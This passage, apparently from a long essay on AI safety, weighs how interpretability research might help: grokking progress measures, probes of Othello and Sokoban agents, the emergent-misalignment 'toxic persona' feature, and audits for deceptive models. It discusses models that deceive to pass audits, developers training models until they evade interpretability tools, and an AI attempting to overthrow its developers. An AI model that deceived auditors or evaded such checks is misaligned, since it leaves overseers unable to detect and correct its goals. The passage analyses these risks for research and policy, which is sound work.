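This is the kind of law that Nanda hoped for, because it predicts when an ability will appear. But Muşat and colleagues studied a mechanism that researchers had understood for years. A forecaster worried about an ability that no model has yet would not know which circuit to analyse.

### Changes that come before behaviour

Nanda's work on grokking provides a better reply to Segerie. In grokking, a network memorises its training data, performs very poorly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly learns to generalise. Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied this puzzling pattern in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account.

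Their main network was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got those pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

Nanda worked out how the finished network does this. One can think of a clock face with 113 hours, on which adding $a$ and $b$ means turning the hand by $a$ hours and then by $b$. The network represents each number by the sines and cosines of angles like these, combines them with trigonometric identities, and gives every possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

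$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ takes five values, the network's key frequencies, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder, because every cosine is then 1. One frequency would hardly be enough, since its cosine for the closest wrong answer is 0.998. The five frequencies have different closest wrong answers, so adding them makes the correct one stand out.

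This account passed demanding tests. Nanda and his colleagues removed everything from the network's output except the components at the key frequencies, and its loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry these frequencies, the network did worse than guessing.

Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training. They measured how well the network did using only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them. These measures changed long before the network's test results:

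| Epochs | Ordinary measurements | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Loss falls on the training data but stays high on new data. | The network memorises, and makes no use of the key frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Loss on both stays flat. | The network relies more and more on the key frequencies. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loss on new data suddenly falls. | The network discards what it had memorised. |

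For 8,000 epochs, the test results showed no apparent progress while the network built the general algorithm. The algorithm was already in place when the results suddenly improved, which happened as the network got rid of the memorised answers. It did so because training included weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, and the general algorithm needs less total weight than memorising does.

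The interpretability measurements could also distinguish between theories that the test results could not. Beren Millidge had suggested that a network that has memorised its data wanders at random among equally good solutions until it happens on one that generalises. This would also produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden improvement. But Nanda's network got steadily closer to the general algorithm, which random wandering would not produce, so the measurements contradicted Millidge's theory, at least for this task.

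The method has a serious weakness as a warning system. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the finished network to choose the key frequencies, so they could not have computed these measures during the original run. They also tried a measure that needs less hindsight, which tracks how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies without specifying which ones. It rose sharply only in the last phase, when test results were also improving. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the transition would occur. Other researchers had also discovered grokking by looking at test results, as Segerie said.

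A more realistic plan would be to learn a mechanism from one training run and watch for it in the next. Even in this simple task, the key frequencies vary between runs, so a monitor would have to detect the general pattern. Larger models may differ more. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2's induction heads use a different mechanism from those in the models they trained. A monitor that detected only one mechanism might therefore miss the same ability when another mechanism produced it.

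Nanda had a more general explanation for sudden changes. An induction head is useless without the earlier head it relies on, and that earlier head may be useless on its own. While both are rudimentary, improving either one barely reduces the loss, so training improves them slowly. As each gets better, the other becomes more useful, and progress accelerates. Nanda suspected that this happens with circuits of every kind, and that the loss curve of a large model looks smooth only because it is the sum of many small jumps at different times. In one of his toy tasks, a network had to learn ten separate rules, and it learned each one in its own jump.

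He also predicted that other tasks with sudden jumps would show grokking if he limited the training data and added weight decay, and they did. One network learned to add five-digit numbers this way from 700 examples, out of ten billion possible pairs. If he is right about large models too, a dangerous ability could arrive suddenly even if the average loss falls smoothly. But he called this part of his account speculative, and he had tested it only on small networks.

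Nanda later said he was proud of the work but that people often overrated it. He thought its main contribution was proving that researchers can reverse engineer a non-trivial algorithm they didn't expect, and he found the explanation of grokking much less interesting. When a reader called it some of the most significant alignment work in recent years, he disagreed. He also admitted that he started it because the puzzle fascinated him while he was on holiday, and worked out its relevance to alignment afterwards.

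### Could researchers predict a model before training it?

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued for extending this work into a science of deep learning, which would cover interpretability as well as how the architecture, data and training method determine what a network learns. An auditor can inspect a model only once it exists, but a good enough theory would let developers predict some of its properties before training it, such as whether it will be able to add two-digit numbers or, much harder, whether it will deceive people.

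Hobbhahn wanted this because of deceptive alignment. Suppose a model of a certain size isn't deceptive, but researchers have strong reasons to expect that one a hundred times larger would be. They would learn very little from testing the larger model's answers, because a deceptive model would pass. They would need to know enough about how size affects models to decide against building it, or to take precautions beforehand. Hobbhahn compared them with nuclear physicists, who can predict quite well from theory what a bomb will do without exploding it in a desert.

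Deep learning theory was far behind physics. Physicists have equations and know from long experience how reliable they are, while Hobbhahn thought that deep learning researchers should aim first for decent educated guesses. He would have accepted a theory in words rather than mathematics if it made good predictions. For example, it might state the conditions under which grokking happens and what changes inside the network when it does.

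Hobbhahn's plan differs from Nanda's argument about prediction mainly in being broader. It includes questions that can be studied without looking inside a network, such as why loss falls so regularly as models grow and how a given loss translates into a particular ability. The plan assumes that the danger will come from neural networks trained in roughly the current way. Hobbhahn thought it was more likely than not a good bet, but he had doubts because the hard part of alignment might have little to do with neural networks, academics were already working on many of the questions, and progress had been slow.

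Other researchers were less hopeful. A commenter on *Science of Deep Learning*, an agenda Hobbhahn had published shortly before, considered the area one of the least useful for people interested in alignment, less useful than even mechanistic interpretability. A more recent post, *Quick Paper Review*, reports that all but three or four groups of independent safety researchers gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago. The pessimism is strongest about the kind of mathematical theory that Hobbhahn did not require, but it also suggests that few people are working on the predictions he wanted.

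*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that developers who want to align a model by choosing its training data need to understand how the data shapes the model's structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. The argument relies on a theory which predicts that training can sometimes favour a simpler solution over a more accurate one. Human values are complicated, so a model might learn a simple and dangerous approximation of them even if the data pointed to something better. Two models could learn different solutions and still give almost the same answers on the training data, so researchers would need to look at a model's structure to test whether it had learned the dangerous approximation.

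### Have the predicted structures turned up?

Researchers have since found several of the structures that alignment theory requires. They started with games, where they know exactly what a model should represent.

One question was whether a model trained only to continue sequences would learn about the world that produced them. If language models had learned only which words tend to follow which, there would be little latent knowledge to elicit and not much for a model to be deceptive about. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board or telling it the rules. After training, only 0.01% of the moves it suggested were illegal.

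They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Probes that could compute only a weighted sum got more than 20% of the squares wrong, but slightly more complex ones got only 1.7% wrong. To check whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the activations to change the colour of one piece on the represented board. The model then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position. Its original moves, judged by the altered board, had an average of 2.68.

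The failure of the simple probes seemed to contradict the idea that networks represent features as directions. Nanda reanalysed the model in 2023 and found that the probes had been trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones, whereas the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. With this distinction, simple probes identified over 99% of the squares. The two studies are strong evidence that predicting sequences can lead a model to represent things it never sees. They also give a reason for caution about negative results, since a reasonable probe had missed a representation that had a simple form.

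The best evidence for learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned by trial and error, with no built-in planner and no model of the game's rules. They guessed which concepts a planner would need and trained simple probes to detect them. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

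Together, the probes' outputs mapped the route the agent was going to take, many moves ahead. The agent built this route over repeated rounds of computation, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revised it when part of it would not work. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan became more accurate. They could also write a different plan into the activations and get the agent to carry it out.

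This meets the standard for learned search in the table above, so it confirms the part of Hubinger's 2019 argument that sceptics might have found most speculative. But the architecture made search relatively easy to learn, because it gives the agent several rounds of computation for each move. The agent also used its plans to solve the puzzle, which is what training rewarded, so the experiment shows that training can produce a planner, but not that the planner will have the wrong goal.

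Researchers have found planning over a much shorter distance in a language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which features influenced each other as Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an answer. They expected the model to write a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme when it reached the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line.

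When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in an unrelated word such as "green", it often wrote a sensible line that led up to that word. Such interventions worked in about 70% of cases across 25 poems. This is strong evidence that a model trained to predict one token at a time can choose a later word and work towards it. So developers can't assume that such models have no planning horizon, which matters for Hubinger's proposal to keep that horizon short. But a plan for one line of verse looks much less far ahead than a plan that extends beyond training. The researchers also said that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

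Neither of these planners was misaligned, but OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, published in June 2025, started from models that were. Earlier that year, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They found that it gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave people, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. It wasn't obvious why insecure code should have this effect, and the answers alone could not explain it.

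Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), compared the model's activations before and after this kind of training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those whose activity had increased most. One of these features responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Fine-tuning on bad examples seems to have made the model act like a kind of character it had already learned from its training data.

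This is the best example so far of the force-multiplier argument, because it explains why one failure spreads from code to other subjects. It also explains why a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, and it is evidence against a simple account in which the model learns a separate bad habit for each subject. It gives less support to theories of deceptive alignment, because the misaligned models often said openly harmful things and nothing in the experiment suggested that they were behaving well to protect a goal.

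The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. OpenAI's researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples in various proportions, and in some cases the feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect and their tests still found no misaligned answers. Nanda's grokking measures had also changed before behaviour did, but only with hindsight and in a tiny network, whereas this was a commercial language model. A developer who already knew about the feature could watch for it in a new training run, although Betley and colleagues first had to discover the failure by asking a model questions.

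## Can interpretability support cooperation, regulation or safer uses of AI?

A developer can act alone on a warning sign like the toxic persona feature, but several entries in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* work only if other people respond to what researchers find. Rival developers might trust each other more, regulators might write better rules, and sceptics might change their minds. Another entry, microscope AI, would let people learn from a model without deploying it.

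### Trust between rival developers

To see why trust matters, suppose two companies are each deciding whether to delay a release for six months of safety work. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 3. A company that releases immediately gets 2 whatever its rival does, and a company that delays alone gets nothing. If a company thinks its rival will delay with probability $p$, it should delay only if

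$$3p > 2$$

so it has to be more than two-thirds confident in its rival. Both companies may rush even though both would prefer a joint delay, because neither can check on the other. If each could look inside the other's model and confirm that the safety work had succeeded, both could afford to wait.

Inspection would not be enough if a company could get a payoff of 4 by releasing while its rival waited. Releasing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the companies would need an agreement with a penalty for breaking it. Interpretability could help show that a company had broken the agreement, but the penalty would have to be imposed by other means.

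The companies would also have to give each other access to their models. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists security and confidentiality among the main obstacles to giving outside assessors deeper access, and reports that most outside assessments are limited to a model's inputs and outputs. A competitor would presumably get less access than an independent assessor. Even an inspector with full access to one model would learn nothing about a second model that the company kept secret. A developer who knew which tool the inspector used could also train a model to pass the inspection, so the tool would have to work despite attempts by the company, as well as the model, to deceive the inspector.

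Segerie thought interpretability was an indirect way to get cooperation. He recommended governance work and outreach, and guessed that the 2023 public statement on AI risk, a one-sentence warning signed by many researchers and company heads, had already produced more coordination than interpretability ever would. He is probably right that outreach comes first, since companies have to want an agreement before they need a way to verify it. But outreach can't fully replace inspection, because a company can't tell from a rival's signature whether the rival has kept its promise.

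### From a norm to a legal duty

Inspection could also spread without direct cooperation, if people came to expect it as part of due diligence or a law required it.

Amodei pointed out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the law already requires lenders to be able to explain their mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models that nobody can explain. Lenders can use older methods instead, but companies that sell large language models have no interpretable version to offer, so a similar rule would in effect ban those models until interpretability tools improved.

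Amodei's April 2025 essay compares the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. But he opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly.

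He also asked for export controls on chips to China. If democracies had a clear lead, he argued, they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems. By his own dates, this might not give them enough time. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Export controls might provide a lead of one or two years, which would be enough only if powerful AI came later than his earliest dates or interpretability improved faster than he expected.

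California passed a transparency law for the largest AI developers in September 2025. It requires them to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to examine a model's internals. The law is close to what Amodei had proposed, and it leaves the choice of tests to the companies.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines model evaluations broadly, as "a range of methods" for assessing a model's risks, which could include both behavioural tests and examinations of internals. It also states that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If interpretability became part of the state of the art,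 companies might have to use it even if the code didn't change. The code also sets different standards for how much access evaluators should get, and the most demanding seems to correspond to white-box access.

Companies don't have to follow the code, and may show in other ways that they comply with the law. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models or recalling them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might also indicate norms that will shape what people expect of developers elsewhere. That would fit Nanda's norm-setting argument, though so far the norm is to evaluate models thoroughly, not specifically to interpret them.

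Anthropic has gone beyond this voluntarily. For example, during a safety assessment it suppressed a model's representation of being tested. Amodei wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought interpretability scans would probably become a key part of how it tests its most capable models, such as those at level 4 of its safety policy. Neither statement commits the company to scanning a model before releasing it.

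Segerie would rather have researchers do technical work that regulators can use now, such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and definitions that policymakers can apply. Regulators can require a company to run a benchmark as soon as one exists, but they can't yet require a reliable search for hidden goals, because nobody knows how to do one. However, if a deceptive model can pass every behavioural test, regulators who rely on benchmarks alone will miss it.

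### Persuading sceptics

Nanda also hoped that real examples of misalignment would persuade sceptics and perhaps help slow the field down. Amodei wrote in 2025 that because models are opaque, it is hard to find definitive evidence of their risks and therefore hard to rally support for addressing them. He said this left people with theoretical arguments that some found compelling and others laughable, and that he could sympathise with both reactions.

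Segerie agreed that showing people a deceptive model could help, but didn't think researchers needed interpretability to do it. Some AI systems already bluff at poker, and Cicero, Meta's AI for the strategy game Diplomacy, conceals information from its opponents. He wasn't sure what a clearer example of inner misalignment would look like to someone without technical training. He also worried that by the time researchers had a real case of deceptive alignment, it would probably be too late.

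Emergent misalignment mostly supports him, since a chatbot that says AIs should enslave people is alarming even without evidence from interpretability. Interpretability is more useful when the behaviour looks harmless. A regulator who saw Anthropic's test model put chocolate in an omelette would probably not worry, but might be more concerned to learn that features about errors in reward models had caused it. However, the regulator can read the recipe without help but would have to trust researchers about what the features mean, so a sceptic who already distrusts AI companies could easily dismiss such evidence.

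Segerie rejected most of Nanda's list, but he considered outreach the best argument for interpretability he had found. He thought interpretability was an engaging introduction to AI research, and that the Othello experiments helped show technical audiences that a model can represent the world behind its data. Researchers could also use strange failures, such as those involving the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", to show that models behave in ways nobody expects. But he already had enough interpretability material for ten hours of teaching and saw no need for more. He thought AI Explained and Rob Miles, who both make videos about AI, had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. He offered no measurements to support this comparison, and they would be hard to make.

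### Would the field notice what it doesn't understand?

Olah argued that interpretability could change the culture among machine learning researchers. As Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah compared them to people who have only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood. Such people might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they had seen somebody carefully analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice if nobody had done so for the next one. Similarly, researchers in 2019 considered it completely normal not to know how their models worked. If they got used to understanding even part of a model, they might start to worry about the rest.

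Segerie thought the opposite was probably happening, with researchers at large companies fascinated by interpretability while they carried on making their models more capable. He considered outreach, interviews, standards and benchmarks much more direct ways to change the culture.

Amodei is an interesting test of the argument because he runs Anthropic, where Olah works. He wrote that it would be "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how very powerful AI systems work, which is the reaction Olah hoped for. But he called for faster progress in interpretability, and did not propose that Anthropic stop building models until it understood them. He also wrote that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that AI companies don't understand their own models. Those people were alarmed just by being told this, without first seeing a well-understood model.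 Olah's argument may still apply to researchers who have worked with black boxes for so long that they no longer find them strange.

### Learning from a model instead of deploying it

Microscope AI is meant to avoid the risk from agents. People only examine the model's internals and then do the task themselves, so the model can't pursue a bad goal in the world. Olah credited the name to Nick Cammarata and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had strongly influenced the idea.

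One reader of Nanda's list was surprised that it didn't mention using interpretability to speed up all the sciences by extracting what models have discovered. Nanda replied that he counted this as microscope AI. The reader said Nanda was underselling the idea.

Segerie objected that the plan goes against almost every economic incentive, because a company with a model that could do valuable work would have to leave it idle while people slowly learned to do the work themselves. He also doubted that people would learn much from the microscope. They can already look up facts that are written down. If finding a fact takes experiments or active reasoning, the model has to be an agent to discover it, which he thought contradicted the idea of a microscope. The remaining possibility is a deep pattern in the training data, but he suspected that a model able to find such patterns just by reading would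 be so capable that it was already dangerous.

His main evidence was that researchers had learned no new chess from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes on positions from 100,000 recorded games to look for concepts such as whether a player is in check or still has both bishops. They found many of these concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game. Many became easy to detect only after about 32,000 of a million training steps. But researchers can train such a probe only for a concept that someone has already defined, so the study couldn't have discovered a new one. McGrath and colleagues noted that the network's later layers might be computing something outside their list.

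In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), two months after Segerie's post, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues reported a search for those missing concepts. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, which its network evaluates. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and worse ones it had considered, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They represented the concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations, and looked for the one that solved

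$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred continuation and a worse one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries, favours a direction that uses few neurons. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

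Fewer than 2% of the directions passed two filters. The researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then kept a concept only if the network's activations on AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than its activations on human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four leading grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

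| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the sacrifice loses if the pawn isn't on h6. The grandmaster called the idea clever and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

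Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because eight gains and two losses among 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error.

A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on randomly chosen positions and showed that it learned less from them. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters, who may just have learned to look for more unusual moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but thought it less likely with players who routinely search for ideas that aren't obvious. They called the human study a proof of concept.

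The study contradicts Segerie's claim that people can't get new knowledge out of a network like AlphaZero, but it supports some of his reasons. He had pointed out that Go players learn from the moves programs play, not from their weights. The grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero's moves and calculations, although the researchers used its internals to choose which positions to show them. Nobody could fully put the concepts into words. AlphaZero had also acquired its knowledge by acting, over a great many games against itself. But it played only on a simulated chessboard, so a system can learn by experiment without being deployed in the world. This would be much harder in medicine, where no simulator is as accurate as one for chess.

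The economic objection still stands. Even after studying, some of the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles, and anyone who only wants a good move can use a chess program. The case for microscope AI is stronger in science, where people want the explanation as well as the answer. Amodei wrote that models find patterns in DNA and protein data that people struggle to understand, and that recent papers had shown interpretability could help people understand them. But extracting this knowledge makes AI safer only if people use it in place of an agent, and a company that has published what its model learned can still deploy the model.

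## What good is finding out that a model is unsafe?

Most plans for using interpretability assume that a company will hold back a model that looks dangerous. The third entry in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, on auditing, treats this as the whole benefit of an audit, because developers whose model fails the audit get a second chance. Even if an audit can detect deception, which is a separate question, Nanda's entry doesn't describe what those developers would have to do next.

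Rohin Shah objected to this in a comment on the list. He argued that if the auditors find that the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If they find that it will kill everybody, the company doesn't deploy it, and someone else destroys the world instead. When a reader asked whether he meant on purpose, Shah said he meant by accident, with another company trying the same approach either without the tools or without taking the care to use them.

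### When would another attempt go better?

Charlie Steiner, replying to Shah, objected to the idea of a second chance. Someone who wants a coin to land heads can flip it again, but Steiner thought attempts to build advanced AI were not independent like coin flips. Developers who got a bad result the first time would get another bad result unless they understood what had gone wrong.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a deceptive model, that the audit catches 80% of deceptive models, and that it wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

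| Model | Fails the audit | Passes the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Sound (900) | 45 | 855 |

If the runs are independent, the developers can keep training new models until one passes. The chance that they deploy a deceptive one is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.875} \approx 2.3\%$$

This is less than a quarter of the risk without an audit, and it costs an average of only 1.14 training runs.

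Now suppose the cause is a fault in the training method, so that either every run produces a deceptive model or none does. The chance that the method has the fault is again one in ten. A faulty method's models fail the audit four times out of five, but if the developers keep training new models, one will eventually pass, after five runs on average. Developers with a sound method also get a pass in the end, so the chance of deploying a deceptive model is still 10%, the same as without the audit.

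The audit would still be useful to developers who were willing to stop. A model is 16 times as likely to fail the audit if it comes from a faulty method as from a sound one, so one failure raises the chance that the method is faulty from 10% to 64%, and a second raises it to 97%. Developers who give up after two failures deploy a deceptive model 3.6% of the time and deploy nothing 6.6% of the time. These figures assume that the audit has an independent 20% chance of missing each deceptive model. If it always catches the models from a particular faulty method, retrying that method adds no risk but never produces a sound model.

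Real training presumably falls somewhere between the two cases. Yudkowsky's view in *AGI Ruin* is close to the second. He argued that even very hard training on an exact objective doesn't make a system adopt that objective as its own goal, because the first solutions that training finds will do well on the objective for other reasons. His main evidence was human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control. If he is right, a new run with different random starting values would usually have the same fault. One example from biology can't establish how often this will happen with neural networks, though Nanda's grokking networks did learn the same general method of adding from one run to the next.

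Steiner concluded that an audit was better suited to quality control, for developers who already had good reason to think they were doing well. He expected it to save them less often, because they would rarely fail, but it might still help them convince others that they knew what they were doing and weren't seeking an advantage at everyone else's expense.

### From seeing the fault to removing it

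Retraining would be more promising if developers could learn from the audit what to change, but Yudkowsky thought they couldn't. He wrote that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not enable anybody to build a high-strength system that isn't. He also thought that nobody had a general way to give a system a particular goal, as opposed to training it to produce particular outputs. Developers might therefore have a perfect description of the bad goal but only the same training methods that had produced it.

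Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), set out what interpretability would have to achieve to solve this problem. He expected AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to a very wide range of new situations but its alignment does not. Interpretability would solve the hard part of alignment only if three things were true:

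1. The tools still worked on fairly difficult concepts after the turn.
2. The system's architecture happened to make it easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
3. The tools gave the developers such a deep understanding of the system that they could use it to do the aiming.

Soares was sceptical of all three. He wrote this as a reply to an imaginary Nanda who asks, "What if we get a lot of interpretability?", and he warned that his imaginary opponents might argue more crudely than the real people did. The real Nanda didn't promise in his entry on auditing that developers could re-aim a finished model. But if they can't, they have to train another, and Steiner's objection applies.

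Soares still wanted humanity to put more effort into interpretability. He expected it to play a smaller role, making some other plan more effective, but nobody had yet found that plan. He complained that researchers were aiming at easier targets, and that they could make this kind of progress and still never reach the ambitious one.

Later experiments provide a partial reply. Examining a model's internals can sometimes show why it is misaligned, and the reason may suggest a remedy. In Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, one team traced a feature to the training documents that had taught the model about errors in reward models. A developer in the same position could remove those documents and train again, which is a much better second attempt than changing the random starting values. The "toxic persona" feature likewise helped explain why a little retraining could undo emergent misalignment.

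In both cases, however, researchers had caused the fault with a particular set of training data, so removing or counteracting that data was an obvious thing to try. Yudkowsky and Soares were worried about a goal that arises from the ordinary training of a very capable system, and that might not be traceable to any data the developers could do without. The experiments also repaired, or could have repaired, the same model that had the fault, so they don't show whether the repair would work in a much stronger one.

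### What happens if only one company audits?

The other half of Shah's objection would apply even if developers could fix every fault they found. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies each deploy one model, that each unaudited model has an independent 10% chance of being deceptive, and that retrying with the audit reduces this to 2.3%.

| Companies that audit | Chance that at least one deploys a deceptive model |
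|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One | 36% |
| All five | 11% |

A company that audits alone reduces its own risk by more than three-quarters, but barely changes the total risk. Yudkowsky made the same point when he wrote that if DeepMind refused to run a dangerous system, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world two years later. The value of those two years would depend on what people could do with them. Soares thought an alliance between developers would ease some of the pressure, but that its leaders would have to be able to tell good plans from bad ones, while the cost of building a dangerous system fell every year.

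Shah himself said an audit could help if the company used its findings to convince everyone else that the danger was real, which would buy time or even lead to a worldwide agreement not to build such systems. But this works only if people were uncertain about the risk beforehand, the tools find evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time changes the outcome. If each condition had an even chance of holding, all three would hold only one time in eight. He preferred to use interpretability during training because it would help there under just two conditions, that training would otherwise produce deception and that the tools remove it. He added that the number of conditions wasn't all that mattered, and that developers could do both, using one kind of tool in training and keeping another for a final audit.

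One reader replied with a more hopeful scenario, in which good tools become widely available and every major company builds them into its development process. A company with a considerable lead would then have time to try again after failing an audit. A company could also warn its rivals that a certain architecture or training method kept producing unsafe models, and they might listen. A fault that every run shares would make this warning useful, because repeated failures are strong evidence against the method and the other companies are probably considering something similar. Shah agreed with the reply after the reader noticed that Shah had been comparing audits with another use of the tools, not calling audits useless.

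In March 2023, Shah added that his original comment had understated the value of auditing, because deep audits also build trust and so give rivals less reason to race. He had no strong opinion about the size of this effect, but thought it seemed important. His original comment had considered only models that were fine anyway and models that someone else would build, and so missed this benefit, which doesn't depend on any model failing an audit.

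Other readers doubted that the company would act if it found its model unsafe. One predicted that if a model was mostly useful and not completely aligned, somebody would deploy it, as OpenAI was then doing with DALL-E, an image generator that drew nurses as women and chief executives as men. Another expected companies to ignore any scheming that fell short of a clear and workable plan to kill many people. Companies might also train the model against the interpretability tool until the tool stopped flagging it, and then deploy it. The second attempt would look successful, but the audit's 80% detection rate might no longer hold for the new model.

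### Checking before the money is spent

A full training run is expensive, and a company that has paid for one has a reason to judge the model's faults acceptable. In his entry on auditing a training run, Nanda proposed that developers stop bad runs early so that each failure costs less. He suggested that they could spend the savings on further attempts, using different training schemes as well as different random starting values.

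Suppose a full run costs $100 million, the developers have $300 million, and the fault is visible after a tenth of the training. If they audit only finished models, they can afford three attempts. If they audit early, each failure costs $10 million, so they can abandon 20 runs and still complete the 21st. Trying different schemes also answers part of Steiner's objection, because developers who don't understand a fault may still find a scheme that avoids it.

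More attempts don't make a passing result more trustworthy. If nine schemes in ten produce deceptive models, the audit from the earlier example will wrongly pass a deceptive model in 18% of attempts and correctly pass a sound one in 9.5%. About 65% of the models that pass will be deceptive, whether developers make three attempts or 300. Retrying is therefore most useful when sound models are common or the audit is very reliable. It also gives developers more chances to collect failures and learn what causes them, which could be more useful than eventually getting a model that passes.

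The plan also works only if the fault appears early. Yudkowsky argued that a system would seriously consider overthrowing its developers only once it expected to succeed, so the developers could not observe this in a weaker version. He also expected a sharp gain in capability to break several safeguards at about the same time.

In his discussion of eliciting latent knowledge, Soares compared interpretability tools to brain scans that scientists take of animals throughout evolution. The animals have an instinct to eat but can't yet represent the idea of genetic fitness, so the scientists decide to correct their goals later, once the animals are clever enough. The scientists can use the scans to explain the visual cortex quite well, and the scans keep working as far as primates. Then the animals suddenly invent language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can no longer interpret the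 scans.

Both arguments assume that the dangerous change comes late and quickly. If misalignment develops gradually, as many of the traits researchers have tracked with persona vectors seem to, early checks would catch more of it.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra
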